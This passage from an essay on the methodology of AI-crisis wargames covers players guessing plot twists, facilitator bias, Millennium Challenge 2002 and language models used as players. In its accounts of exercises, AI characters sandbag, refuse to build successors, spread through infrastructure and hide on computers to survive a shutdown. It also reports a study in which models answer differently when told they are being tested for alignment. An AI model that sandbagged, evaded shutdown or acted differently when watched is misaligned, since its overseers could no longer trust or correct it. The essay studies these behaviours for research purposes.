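Smith and colleagues found that players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected, and that mobilising against China was incompatible with seeking its rapid cooperation against a rogue AI. Players considered a Chinese attack an act of war. They thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China, if terrorists were responsible. Mobilising against China would also make such a coalition very difficult.

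Players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They also worried about a second attack, and said that not knowing whether one was coming would push them towards more aggressive action.

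In the second turn, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through machinery worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want. In all four runs, players wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance for this kind of emergency. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that any international response would need. Two groups couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy suspect machines themselves.

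The facilitator then asked players to evaluate their first-turn decisions. This is useful, but by then the players knew the answer, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest they would have overestimated how strongly the early evidence pointed to it. A player's note from the end of the first turn would be better evidence of what seemed sensible at the time.

### Did the players see it coming?

Smith and colleagues don't say whether players knew the scenario's title or theme beforehand, which matters because the words "Robot Insurgency" nearly give away the second turn. Even without the title, players may have known they were coming to a "Day After AGI" exercise, and RAND had chosen its analysts for their familiarity with AI. In the published summary of the first turn, the government also considers a shutdown "to contain AI agents". Either the opening briefing raised that possibility, or whoever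 wrote the summary already had the second turn in mind.

There is some evidence that players hadn't guessed the twist. All four groups discussed who was responsible, and they took China seriously enough as a suspect to talk about acts of war. But a player who has guessed the twist may keep quiet to avoid spoiling it for others.

The main finding holds even if every player guessed that a rogue AI was involved, because the finding is conditional. Officials who blame China will want one thing, and officials who blame a rogue AI will want something incompatible with it. Readers can check that reasoning without knowing what the players expected. Players' guesses would do much more to undermine a claim about how soon a government would suspect an AI. To a lesser extent, they also weaken the list of no-regret measures, since isolating data centres may look like an obvious precaution partly because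 the player already suspects that a rogue AI is running in them.

### From 2% to 6%, or from 50% to 75%

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an idea of how much a guess about the game can matter. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true

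Suppose, using invented numbers, that real officials think there is a 2% chance that a rogue AI is behind a cyberattack, while players RAND has invited to an AGI exercise start at 50%. Both groups then learn that the malicious code rewrites itself unusually fast, which is three times as likely if a rogue AI is responsible as if it isn't. The officials' odds rise from 2/98 to 6/98, a probability of about 6%, while the players' odds rise from 1/1 to 3/1, a probability of 75%.

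If more evidence of the same strength arrives, and each piece is independent of the others, the two groups' estimates develop as follows:

| Pieces of evidence | Officials | Players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 | 6% | 75% |
| 2 | 16% | 90% |
| 3 | 36% | 96% |
| 4 | 62% | 99% |

Suppose both groups would ask China for help once they thought it more likely than not that a rogue AI was responsible. The players need one piece of evidence to reach that conclusion, and the officials need four. If one piece arrives each week, the exercise will show the government asking for help three weeks sooner than it really would.

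Rogue AIs are probably a much more common cause of trouble in AGI exercises than in the world, so the players are right to expect one. Telling them to be more objective would do little good, because their inference about the exercise is sound. It becomes a mistake only when a researcher applies it to a real government.

### What the title and the genre give away

Organisers often supply such clues when they aren't trying to hide anything. The Institute for Security and Technology called its 2025 exercise "Responding to Crisis Scenarios around AI Risks and the Future of Conflict", and used its own research to introduce it before play. A participant who then met an unexplained failure would have had good reason to suspect AI. Contrary Research, in the introduction to a simulation based on *AI 2027*, tells players that by late 2027 the most advanced AI will turn out to be scheming against its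 creators while appearing compliant. That is reasonable for a game about what to do with such a system, but would not suit a study of how long people take to notice one.

Players also learn from stories about earlier exercises. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes one in which the AI openly went rogue and the players, who included well-known AI thinkers and former government figures, had every server unplugged. They still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and by then the AI was hiding on a few computers. Someone who has read this will come to the next exercise expecting the AI to turn hostile and believing that a slow shutdown is useless. A real president might well not hold the second belief, though it may be correct, so an exercise with several such readers would make governments look more decisive than they are.

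### Cyber Surprise

One way to stop players guessing the answer is to leave it out of the scenario. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about a RAND report, describes six sessions held in 2025, again with players as members of the Principals Committee. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can find and repair weaknesses in software. American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon.

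The evidence pointed to Beijing but was not conclusive. The Chinese state might have ordered the attacks, its AI might have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else might have been exploiting the confusion. Players never found out which, and they complained that they also knew too little about LING MAO's abilities and the progress of American models. Many still wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model.

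The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a set of cyber wargames in which uncertainty had a different effect. Players facing attacks that might have come from China or Russia held back from quick retaliation because they weren't sure who was responsible. One said, "We want to impose costs but not escalate." The difference may be that players in Cyber Surprise had a lot to lose by waiting, since American access was disappearing by the day and several of them saw the situation as "use it or lose it". The opening of that game also presented a Chinese system as the problem before any attack took place. The two sets of games differed in too many ways to be sure of the explanation, but together they are evidence against any simple rule that uncertainty about the culprit makes governments cautious.

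It is also hard to tell whom the Cyber Surprise players blamed, because sabotaging LING MAO makes sense whether Beijing is using it as a weapon or it has escaped. Leaving the culprit unnamed removes the twist, but players can still suspect one culprit more than the others. It also prevents researchers from seeing what players do when they discover they were wrong, which was the most instructive part of Robot Insurgency.

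### Drawing the AI's goals at random

In each run of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the person playing the AI draws its goals from a distribution that includes misaligned goals, aligned goals and mixtures of the two, so even opponents who have played before can't be certain of its goals.

According to a second-hand account of one run, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know it. Whenever the Western powers tried to get it to show what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. This horrified the other Western players, who assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the AI's player explained that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

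They had reason to be alarmed, because an AI that refuses to do as it is asked is a problem for its owners whatever its reasons. But the refusal was weak evidence about the AI's goals. In another run, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build much more capable successors because they didn't think they could control them. In a third, an AI with mostly good goals stopped helping to develop more capable systems until the American companies put people it trusted in charge. If aligned and misaligned AIs hold back about equally often, seeing one hold back should barely change a player's estimate of whether it is aligned. Players who already expect betrayal are likely to read it as confirmation.

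The opposite mistake is also possible. In the Optimal China run, the AI wanted power but had some ethical limits. The American companies missed this because their safety tests mainly targeted flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. Real companies could easily make the same mistake. The run is a useful warning because the AI's goals were fixed before anyone designed the tests.

A random draw helps only if the result stays secret, which is difficult when everyone sits together. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI at a conference table of a dozen people, directly across from the president. The president's player can then pick up cues that a real president wouldn't get from a language model, such as the AI's player leaving to consult the facilitator or smiling at the wrong moment.

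Separating the players creates a different problem, because they may no longer know the same things about the game. In the online run of Intelligence Rising that ended in a nuclear strike, the facilitator told only China's player, in a private call, that other countries would condone the use of military force. China's player, who had previously considered only anonymous cyberattacks, then attacked.

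### Players who have been here before

The same player had an advantage from the beginning because they had played Intelligence Rising before. This explains their secret moves in the first round, while the others were still learning the rules, and the player admitted afterwards that it had been a little unfair. The run mainly showed that experienced players know which of the game's resources are worth collecting early, but somebody unaware of the player's experience might have concluded that China is a patient strategist.

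RAND's exercises have fewer rules to master, so returning players have an advantage mostly because they know the plot. Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total. At two hours a run, players took part at least 700 times, but the total doesn't show how many different people played. Anyone who has played Robot Insurgency knows who carried out the attack. Since October 2025, people who haven't played can also find out from the public summary by Smith and colleagues, which identifies the attackers as rogue AI agents. RAND plans to run the scenario again with better-developed options for the players, but the later groups will be harder to surprise than the first four.

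Experience also helps players. A practice round prevents confusion like the Alphabet player's over secret actions. Organisers can get that benefit without the harm by letting newcomers practise the rules on a different scenario from the one used in the real exercise.

### Keeping the secret and measuring the guesses

Since some guessing is inevitable, the most useful thing organisers can do is find out what players have guessed. Before the first briefing and at the end of each turn, players can privately write down who or what they think is responsible and how sure they are. The first answer shows what they expected before play, and later changes show how they read the evidence. For example, two players might both end the first turn 75% sure that a rogue AI is responsible, after one began at 50% and the other at 10%. The first treated the evidence as three times as likely if a rogue AI was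 responsible than if it wasn't, and the second treated it as 27 times as likely. Only the second player's answer suggests that the briefing was alarming. The question should be open-ended, because a printed list that includes "rogue AI" would suggest that answer to players.

Players should give separate answers for themselves and their characters, as with beliefs about AI risk. A player may be nearly certain that the organisers have chosen a rogue AI as the culprit and still think that the secretary of state they are playing would blame China.

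The next step is to randomise the hidden state. RAND could keep the first turn of Robot Insurgency unchanged, prepare three second turns in which the attackers are China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and roll a die to choose between them. It would also need to give the game a more neutral title, so that the title didn't hint at the attacker. The organisers could then see whether the no-regret measures still looked wise in all three cases, and what happened to a group that had mobilised against the wrong party. However, players would still suspect a rogue AI more than a real official would. If they know that the three endings are equally likely, they start at 33% for a rogue AI and reach 60% after evidence as strong as that in the invented example. To bring them closer to 2%, the organisers would have to state in the briefing how unlikely the intelligence agencies considered such an attack beforehand.

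Decoy scenarios reduce the initial suspicion more naturally. Suppose an institute runs exercises on bank failures, epidemics and sabotage as well as AI, invites people to "a national security exercise", and makes a rogue AI responsible in one crisis out of ten. A well-informed player should then start with a 10% suspicion of a rogue AI and reach 25% after the same evidence. The other nine exercises are not wasted if colleagues have their own reasons for running them. This will be much harder for an organisation known only for its work on AI.

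Separate rooms are worthwhile for parties that would be apart in reality, such as Washington and Beijing, or a company's managers and its AI. They would make RAND's format worse, because a Principals Committee meets in one room. When teams are in separate rooms, the facilitator should visit each one on a fixed timetable, even with nothing to say, so that a visit doesn't reveal that something is going on.

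The organisers should also log who learned what, when and from whom, including answers the facilitator gives in private. Researchers can then check whether a player acted on something their character could not have known. The log is useful even when two teams never meet. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), one human and one AI version of the National Security Council handled the same Taiwan crisis with the same background, instructions and news. Staff members played China against both and were told to respond to each council independently. But they knew what both councils had done, so an idea from one game could have influenced their moves in the other. A separate China team for each council, with its own log, would have avoided this.

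The simplest way to stop players from relying on a remembered plot is to recruit people who don't already know it. Organisers should ask everyone which exercises they have played and which reports they have read, and publish a summary of the answers. Former players can still help by checking the briefing for giveaways or by playing a character who would know the secret anyway.

### The cost of deceiving players

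One objection to this secrecy is that it may put off the people organisers most want to recruit, who are few, busy and careful of their reputations. A former defence secretary who accepts an invitation to discuss cyberattacks, then finds that the scenario is about fighting robots, may not come again and may tell her friends. Deception also damages the exercise itself, because players who suspect a trick treat every odd detail as a clue and try to work out what is hidden instead of acting as officials would.

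I think the objection applies to lying but mostly not to withholding facts. Officials are used to acting on incomplete information, and no reasonable player expects to see the second turn in advance. The organisers can say in the invitation that the exercise concerns a national emergency, that they will hold back some facts, and that they will explain everything afterwards. Players who accept have agreed to be surprised. But organisers should not lie about the exercise's purpose or use fake news items that players might take for real, even where doing so would produce a cleaner result.

 

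Withholding the theme still makes an exercise harder to organise and prepare for. Organisers who need AI specialists have to explain why they want them, and an official can't ask her department for the right papers if she doesn't know the subject. Whether to withhold it depends on the purpose of the exercise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises meant to prepare senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France for emerging AI risks, so hiding the subject from them would have achieved little. A researcher who wants to know how soon a cabinet would suspect an AI has a much better reason to keep the subject out of the invitation and the title.

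## How scenario writers and facilitators shape the result

The facilitator who holds the information hidden from players often also decides what their actions achieve. The players base their next decisions on those rulings, so what happens in a run depends on the facilitator's beliefs about the world as well as the players'.

### One action, from declaration to news

If the American team in Intelligence Rising writes, "We take control of Microsoft's AI division," the facilitator first has to decide whether a government can attempt this at all, and then how likely it is to succeed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe two ways their facilitators made such attempts harder: a dice roll against the country's internal stability, which represented opposition in Congress, and a contest of soft power between the government and the company, which represented a lawsuit. A facilitator could require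 both, or neither.

If the attempt succeeds, the facilitator has to decide what the government gains. In one example from the paper, China nationalises Baidu and gains enough cyber power to have a decisive advantage. Another facilitator might have decided that Baidu's best engineers emigrated.

The facilitator then tells the other teams what has happened. "Washington secures a vital laboratory" and "Washington seizes Microsoft" could describe the same event, but the second is more likely to alarm the Beijing team. A facilitator can also build assumptions about society into the news. At the end of one early, unstructured game that Avin and colleagues describe, the facilitator decided that unemployment in 2035 stood at 17.1%, but that most people were content because of universal basic income and other social services. A facilitator who expects mass unemployment to cause riots would have given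 the same three presidents a very different situation to manage.

Small differences between facilitators compound over a run. Suppose nationalising an AI company helps the government only if the plan gets through Congress, survives the courts, keeps the researchers and doesn't provoke Chinese sabotage. A facilitator who gives each step an 80% chance gives the whole plan a 41% chance (0.8⁴), while one who gives each step 60% gives the plan 13%. Players would probably accept either facilitator's rulings as reasonable, but they would form different views of nationalisation.

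### Rules, judgment, argument or a separate team

Wargamers have long disagreed about how much to leave to judgment. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) reports that the Prussians tried to create rigid rules for calculating the result of every engagement. Methods that relied on the game director's judgment became more popular as wargaming spread after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870.

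Rules and dice apply equally to every team, and outsiders can inspect them. The odds still reflect the designer's beliefs, but the designer sets those odds before anyone knows who will benefit. The weakness of rules and dice is that players keep trying things the rules don't cover.

An expert can rule on anything, but often has to do it quickly. The four teams in Intelligence Rising can together submit eight policy actions per turn, so a facilitator who allows 15 minutes to resolve a turn has less than two minutes for each, even before dealing with research. One player had tried both the AI Futures Project's exercise, which took more than six hours, and a similar AI game that took an hour and a half. The player wished that either could respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt that the game master's time to make quick, ad hoc rulings limited both. The problem is likely to be worse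 in megagames, which have dozens of players. In the experiments by Epley and colleagues, people in a hurry relied more on their own point of view, and a facilitator with a queue of players probably does too.

In an argument-based matrix game, the players help judge whether actions succeed. A player states an action, its intended effect and why it would work. The others give reasons why it might fail, and the facilitator weighs the arguments to set the odds, then rolls the dice. (Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "matrix game" for a more numerical method, in which a table scores an action by the resources behind it.) The argument-based method makes the reasoning explicit and draws on everyone's knowledge. It also favours articulate players, and it won't correct a belief that everyone in the room shares. If they all expect AI companies to race, a player who argues that one would stop will get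 poor odds.

Organisers can also appoint a separate adjudicating team, which wargamers call a white cell. Its members have more time to think than a lone facilitator and have no team to favour. This requires more people, and the white cell still answers to whoever runs the exercise.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over a white cell concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week American military exercise that cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. Joint Forces Command ran it to test ideas for winning wars quickly with better information and technology. Some of the fighting was simulated on computers and some used real troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side.

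Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. He recounts that Van Riper struck first, with missiles and speedboats full of explosives, and sank 19 simulated American ships, including an aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told the white cell to refloat the ships. He had real paratroopers and marines waiting to practise an invasion, and they were available for only 36 hours.

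Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, gives a somewhat different account. It says the white cell counted four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, and arrived at this number by working out how many ships the American side needed to continue. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had judged the losses to be higher. Someone then discovered that the software had wrongly prevented American missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the officer removed all hits by aircraft-launched missiles from his assessment, the losses fell by only one ship, so the software fault doesn't explain the white cell's ruling.

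The white cell later made the enemy expose its air defences and forbade it to fire on transport aircraft. When American planners couldn't gather enough force to take four islands, the white cell had the defenders of two of them surrender. Van Riper also wanted to use chemical weapons if American troops invaded. The exercise director told him that this didn't fit his assigned persona, although Van Riper maintains that the persona clearly allowed it. Van Riper gave up command after six days. Zenko quotes the official final report's admission that the enemy's free play was eventually "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

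Van Riper was hardly neutral, since he already doubted the ideas under test and, Zenko writes, set out to expose their shortcomings. Kernan's decision to refloat the ships was also defensible. Thousands of troops had interrupted their normal training to take part, and restarting a lost battle is sensible when the purpose is training. Gilmore (2002), writing for the American Forces Press Service, quotes Kernan as saying that with limited time "sometimes you interfere a little bit".

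Continuing to treat the restarted battle as a test was a mistake. Officials announced that the exercise had validated all 11 major concepts, even though the enemy had not been free to act for much of it. The best evidence came from the first attack, which the white cell partly overruled. The American commander who lost his fleet in that attack called it a great lesson.

Facilitators of AI exercises face a similar temptation on a smaller scale. If a team shuts down every data centre in the first turn of a session booked for five hours, the facilitator has a strong reason to rule that some stayed online.

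### Downes-Martin on adjudicators

Adjudicators can determine what happens without orders from above. Downes-Martin (2011), in *Adjudication*, argues that they become the dominant players in any exercise about a new kind of problem. In a tank battle, physics and long experience of small-unit combat show what could happen. But there are almost no past cases of his example, an information war during a regional nuclear conflict. The adjudicators therefore make up how the world works as they go along, knowing no more than the players, and they also control what each team learns. He asks why, if their expert advisers know more, those experts aren't playing.

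His argument applies at least as well to AI exercises. No government has ever nationalised a laboratory close to building AGI, so a facilitator who gives the attempt a 60% chance of success has no record to check that estimate against.

Downes-Martin adds that adjudicators tend to be senior people whose past successes have made them overconfident. He also borrows three risk factors from research on scientific fraud: the perpetrators thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody expected their experiments to be exactly reproducible. He thinks all three are likely to be present in important wargames. This explains how bias could enter unnoticed, but it isn't evidence of how often it does.

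He proposes that analysts study the adjudicators' decisions as closely as the players'. He also suggests they focus more on what players believe and less on what they do. His reasons are that people are bad at predicting how they would act with different information, while their beliefs tend to persist even when they see contrary evidence. In a 2009 nuclear wargame at the US Naval War College, researchers compared the message each team meant to send with the message its opponent received.

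This would suit AI exercises well. Suppose the American team pauses a training run to reassure China, and the Chinese team takes the pause as cover for a secret project. The misunderstanding is worth knowing about even if all the facilitator's odds were wrong. But Downes-Martin only hypothesizes that beliefs carry over from games to real life. The facilitator may also have caused the misunderstanding by announcing the pause in a suspicious tone.

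### The designers of Intelligence Rising and their findings

The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who also helped to design the game and write the paper, compiled their findings in discussions led by a fourth author who was not a facilitator. They acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions "both explicitly and implicitly". They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly compared notes. Even so, their rulings differed, not only on nationalisation but also on how safe an advanced AI system was. The safety ruling could matter a great deal, because it helps to decide whether humanity survives. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report which facilitator's games ended better.

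The designers' beliefs also determined who was in the game. In early free-form runs, they tried teams that neither developed advanced AI nor directly governed it. These teams had little effect on events, which the designers cite as a reason that a game with so few actors can still be plausible. But Avin and colleagues say the results of actions in these games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". If a facilitator believes that a charity or the United Nations can't influence an AI company, that team will achieve little, and designers can't test that belief in a later version that leaves the team out. Small AI companies also appeared only as outside shocks, although the designers later noted that start-ups were producing the best-performing AI products.

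For most of the patterns they saw in play, Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the rules most relevant to them. This makes it possible to ask which patterns the rules could have produced, and how a different rule would test them:

| Pattern | Rule that could produce it | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race each other | Each advance unlocks others, and some increase a company's capacity for research | Remove the increase in research capacity |
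| Teams accumulate researchers, data and computing power | One score covers all three and drives progress | Make each extra unit of capacity worth less |
| Cyber power is often decisive late in the game | A team that steals a rival's AI secrets on the last turn may be able to deploy a system of its own at once | Make the thief wait a turn |
| Governments react late | A government gets two policy actions per two-year turn | Give it four |
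| Agreements to slow down collapse | The facilitator can privately ask each party whether it will comply or cheat | Make cheating cost an action |

The rule in the last row may make a team decide whether to cheat when it would not otherwise have considered it.

The rule for the final safety check makes a bad ending more likely as more teams deploy. When several teams deploy their most advanced AI on the last turn, which often happens, each rolls separately to see whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if any system fails. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 80% for one team, 64% for two and 51% for three. These figures assume that the systems fail independently. If they all relied on the same safety research and always succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 80% however many teams deployed. The game therefore can't be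 used as evidence that the world is safer with fewer AI developers. A facilitator can also cause several teams to finish together by announcing that somebody outside the game has made the last discovery they all needed.

A pattern that follows from the rules may still be realistic, because the designers presumably wrote the rules to match what they knew about the industry. But such a pattern only illustrates the designers' theory and doesn't test it. Patterns that no rule requires reveal more about the players. For example, the facilitators presented China and its technology company as separate teams, but the two usually sat at the same table and planned together without being told to. This probably reflects what these players believed about Chinese companies.

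The game's deliberately fast AI progress also helps explain why governments react late. A government has two policy actions to deal with each new generation of AI if one arrives every turn, and four if one arrives every other turn. The designers chose this pace partly because they needed advanced AI to arrive while world politics was still recognisable, since they didn't think they could run a realistic game set in 2050 or 2100. Avin and colleagues say they point out the faster pace in every debriefing, which should stop players from taking the game's timetable as a forecast. But readers of the findings also need to know how much the results would change at half the speed. Giving governments two policy actions per turn may be unrealistic even if the pace is realistic.

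### Bosses, senior players and sponsors

The people who commission an exercise can influence it too. Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, warns game directors about the sponsor, the senior players and the directors' own superiors. He has seen a retired three-star officer redesign a game during play, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had sponsored it. In another case, a senior leader and the sponsor's representative forced the director to change the game halfway through, and nobody could relate what happened before the changes to what happened after.

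Some sponsors arrive with an answer they want to promote, and others haven't worked out what they want to know. When Downes-Martin insisted on meeting one sponsor in person, the sponsor flatly contradicted his own staff about the exercise's main objective. Downes-Martin advises directors to ask sponsors what they want, why they want it and why they don't already have it, then get them to agree to a written statement of objectives. He also recommends that the sponsor not control the money for the exercise.

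RAND's AGI exercises don't have a sponsor of this kind. RAND says it started the work behind its report on 26 runs independently and paid for it from gifts and its own income. The donors it names include Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving, Longview and Founders Pledge, all of which also support work on risks from advanced AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and its published accounts of the exercises give no reason to doubt this.

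Even donors who never interfere affect which exercises take place. People who worry about AI catastrophes are more likely to pay for exercises about them than for exercises in which AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, just as defence ministries mostly pay for exercises about war. This doesn't make any single exercise less sound, but the number of exercises about rogue AI is better evidence of what funders consider important than of how likely a rogue AI is.

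The Long Term Future Fund, which is part of the effective altruism movement, first funded Intelligence Rising, and an individual donor funded it later. Clients paid for roughly half of the runs. The facilitators received a fixed rate for these runs, and often waived it, so their pay didn't depend on how a game ended.

### Moves that no rulebook foresees

Even after Millennium Challenge and Downes-Martin's critique, removing judgment altogether would defeat the purpose of many AI exercises. Suppose a team offers to let its rival's inspectors live inside its data centres. No designer has written odds for this, and a facilitator who allows only listed actions would have to reject perhaps the best idea of the day. A facilitator who knows something about arms inspections can give a sensible ruling and explain it. Avin and colleagues found that some players happily worked around their game's research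 system, inventing products and organisations that the system didn't include.

Professional wargamers defend judgment on similar grounds. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from an American defence research centre, concludes that such games will still need human adjudicators, who should have better tools. In War on the Rocks, staff of the Naval War College reject the idea that adding technology to a wargame necessarily makes its analysis more rigorous. They have an interest in saying so, since they do this work themselves, but they are right that a computer program also depends on human judgment, because somebody chose its numbers, and players find those numbers harder to argue with.

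The judgment of scenario writers and facilitators does the least harm to an exercise's validity when the organisers only want to show that something could happen, and the most when they count how many runs ended well.

### Safeguards

Organisers should publish the scenario, the rules (including the odds) and a log of the important rulings. Each entry in the log needs only the action, its chance of success, the result and a sentence of explanation. A reader who thinks Congress would never allow a nationalisation can then see which later events to disregard. If the scenario must stay secret for future runs, organisers can publish it after the final run.

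The log should also include every time the facilitator overruled a result or forbade a move. Van Riper's report is a good model because it describes each restriction and rates how much it would affect the assessment of the concepts, from minor to very significant. If a facilitator has to undo a disaster so the session can continue, the test should end there, and the organisers should report the rest as a new run with a new starting point.

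Different people should design the game, rule on the actions and analyse the results. If a team is too small for this, keeping the analyst separate is probably most important, because someone who didn't write the rules will more easily notice when the rules produced the finding.

For the few rulings that matter most, two adjudicators can each write down a probability before they discuss it. If one puts the chance of a takeover at 70% and the other at 30%, play can continue at 50%, and the researchers can report the disagreement. Adjudicators with similar backgrounds may agree and both be wrong, so the second should come from another field or hold different views on AI risk.

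Replaying an important move with a different outcome shows how much the result depended on it. If a takeover attempt failed, for example, the group can return to that turn after the debriefing, assume the attempt succeeded and play on for half an hour. Knowing how the first version ended will affect what the players do, so a fresh group is better if the organisers can find one. The organisers can also test how much the pace mattered by running the scenario at half the speed.

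Finally, outsiders can run the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run exercises on the future of AI and compare lessons. If new facilitators use the Intelligence Rising rules and governments in the game still react late, the original three facilitators are probably not the cause, but the rules might be. To test the rules, another team would have to write its own, ideally without reading the first team's findings.

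## Language models as players

Replaying a scenario with new facilitators or new rules takes more groups than most organisers can recruit, so some researchers use language models as players instead. The model receives a role brief and makes that role's decisions. It costs little to run and can play the same crisis a hundred times in an afternoon. But its training data contains far more text than any human player has read, quite possibly including the report on the previous run of the exercise.

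### How a model takes a turn

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes one such system, Snow Globe, from the research arm of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. On each turn, the program sends the model the role brief, the history of the game and a question such as "What action or actions do you take in response?" The model replies in ordinary prose, so it can propose anything. When several players form a team, each answers separately and the team's leader, also a model, combines the answers.

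Another model, the adjudicator, receives every side's plans and an instruction to combine them into a story of what happens over the next month. The story is added to the history, and the next turn begins. Adding the words "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to produce events that no player had ordered, such as riots. When adjudication went wrong, the model usually repeated itself from turn to turn or made up plans that the players hadn't proposed.

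A model in such a system carries over only the contents of the history from one turn to the next. Organisers can therefore control exactly what each player learns during the game by keeping a separate, incomplete history for each one. Replies also vary at random, so the same opening leads to different games, and organisers usually run each opening many times.

### What the model has already read

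Organisers have much less control over what a model learned before the game. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, a system in which models replay the two world wars. A model that plays a European government in July 1914 has been trained on many accounts of what happened next. Human players know about the First World War too, but Fischhoff could find students who had never heard of the British campaign against the Gurkhas. It would be difficult to find a capable model that hadn't been trained on text about that campaign.

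The obvious remedy is to tell the model to forget, as Fischhoff told his students. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests prompts that say the model's memory ends on a certain date and forbid it to use anything later. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tests this kind of instruction on nine models with 470 yes-or-no forecasting questions and finds that it fails. If it worked, a model would do no better on questions settled before its training data ended than on questions settled afterwards. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) proposes a prompt based on recall as an improvement on simply telling the model to forget.

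Fictional characters provide a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly what a character has experienced at each point in the story. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used 10,895 test items to examine models playing 14 characters from four series of novels, each at a fixed moment. Harry Potter in his fifth year at school shouldn't know whom he will marry, but in one example the model playing him mentions his wife. Other questions concern scenes that the character missed, such as Harry receiving his invisibility cloak when Hermione wasn't there. Errors were common even in GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time. They became less common, but didn't disappear, when the model first worked out when an event happened and who was present. *ArcANE* (2026), a newer test of a similar kind, puts a character at several stages of life into the same situation.

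Errors about scenes a character missed are more worrying for an exercise. A model that confuses what happened in the story with what its character saw could have the treasury secretary mention a private call between the president and Beijing.

A model's training data may also include descriptions of the exercise itself, such as the public summary of Robot Insurgency. The model's official knowledge cutoff, the date after which its developer says its knowledge stops, is not enough to rule this out, and its release date is a safer limit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have information about events from a few months after its official cutoff, and describes one that denied having any, in line with that cutoff.

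### When one model writes every part

The simplest way to simulate a negotiation is to ask one model to write the whole conversation, but that model then has both sides' secrets. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They used 90 social situations, such as haggling over an antique chair, in which each character had a private goal. In one version, a single model wrote both parts. In another, two models played one character each, and each was given only its own character's information. In a third, each of the two models was also given the other character's goal and secrets. The researchers ran 450 simulations of each version with GPT-3.5 and another 450 with Mixtral, and had GPT-4 score how well the characters achieved their goals.

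Characters did significantly better when one model wrote both of them, and also when two separate players could see each other's secrets. In the cooperative task of finding a mutual friend, seeing the other's information accounted for nearly all of the single writer's advantage. In bargaining, however, even players who could see each other's limits did worse than the single writer. The single writer's characters always reached a deal, while separate players tended to walk away when agreement looked unlikely.

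If the same thing happens in an AI exercise, a single model that writes both the US and Chinese sides will produce a treaty far too often. Readers might not notice, because human judges found the single model's dialogues more natural. Both models tested are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones. Better models may well bargain more skilfully with partial information, but a single model writing both sides would still already know each side's secrets.

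### One sentence about a test

Models can respond to demand characteristics too. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. He set each of five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to low or high, and had each model rate all 32 combinations ten times. He then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

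Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. One went from 26.8 to almost zero. The sentence also changed which facts influenced the models most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 once it was added. Relative to the spread of the answers, the effect of domestic support halved.

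This means the bias from suspecting a test doesn't cancel out when a researcher compares two versions of a game. A researcher studying how much domestic support matters would get different answers from models that had read the sentence and models that hadn't. If the suspicion lowered every answer by 13 points, the difference between versions would stay the same.

Chupilkin told the models they were being tested, so his experiment doesn't show how they behave when they work it out for themselves. But a brief about two invented countries in a rare-earth dispute, with a list of numbered options, looks a lot like a test, so models might recognise it as one.

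### From Rivera to Payne

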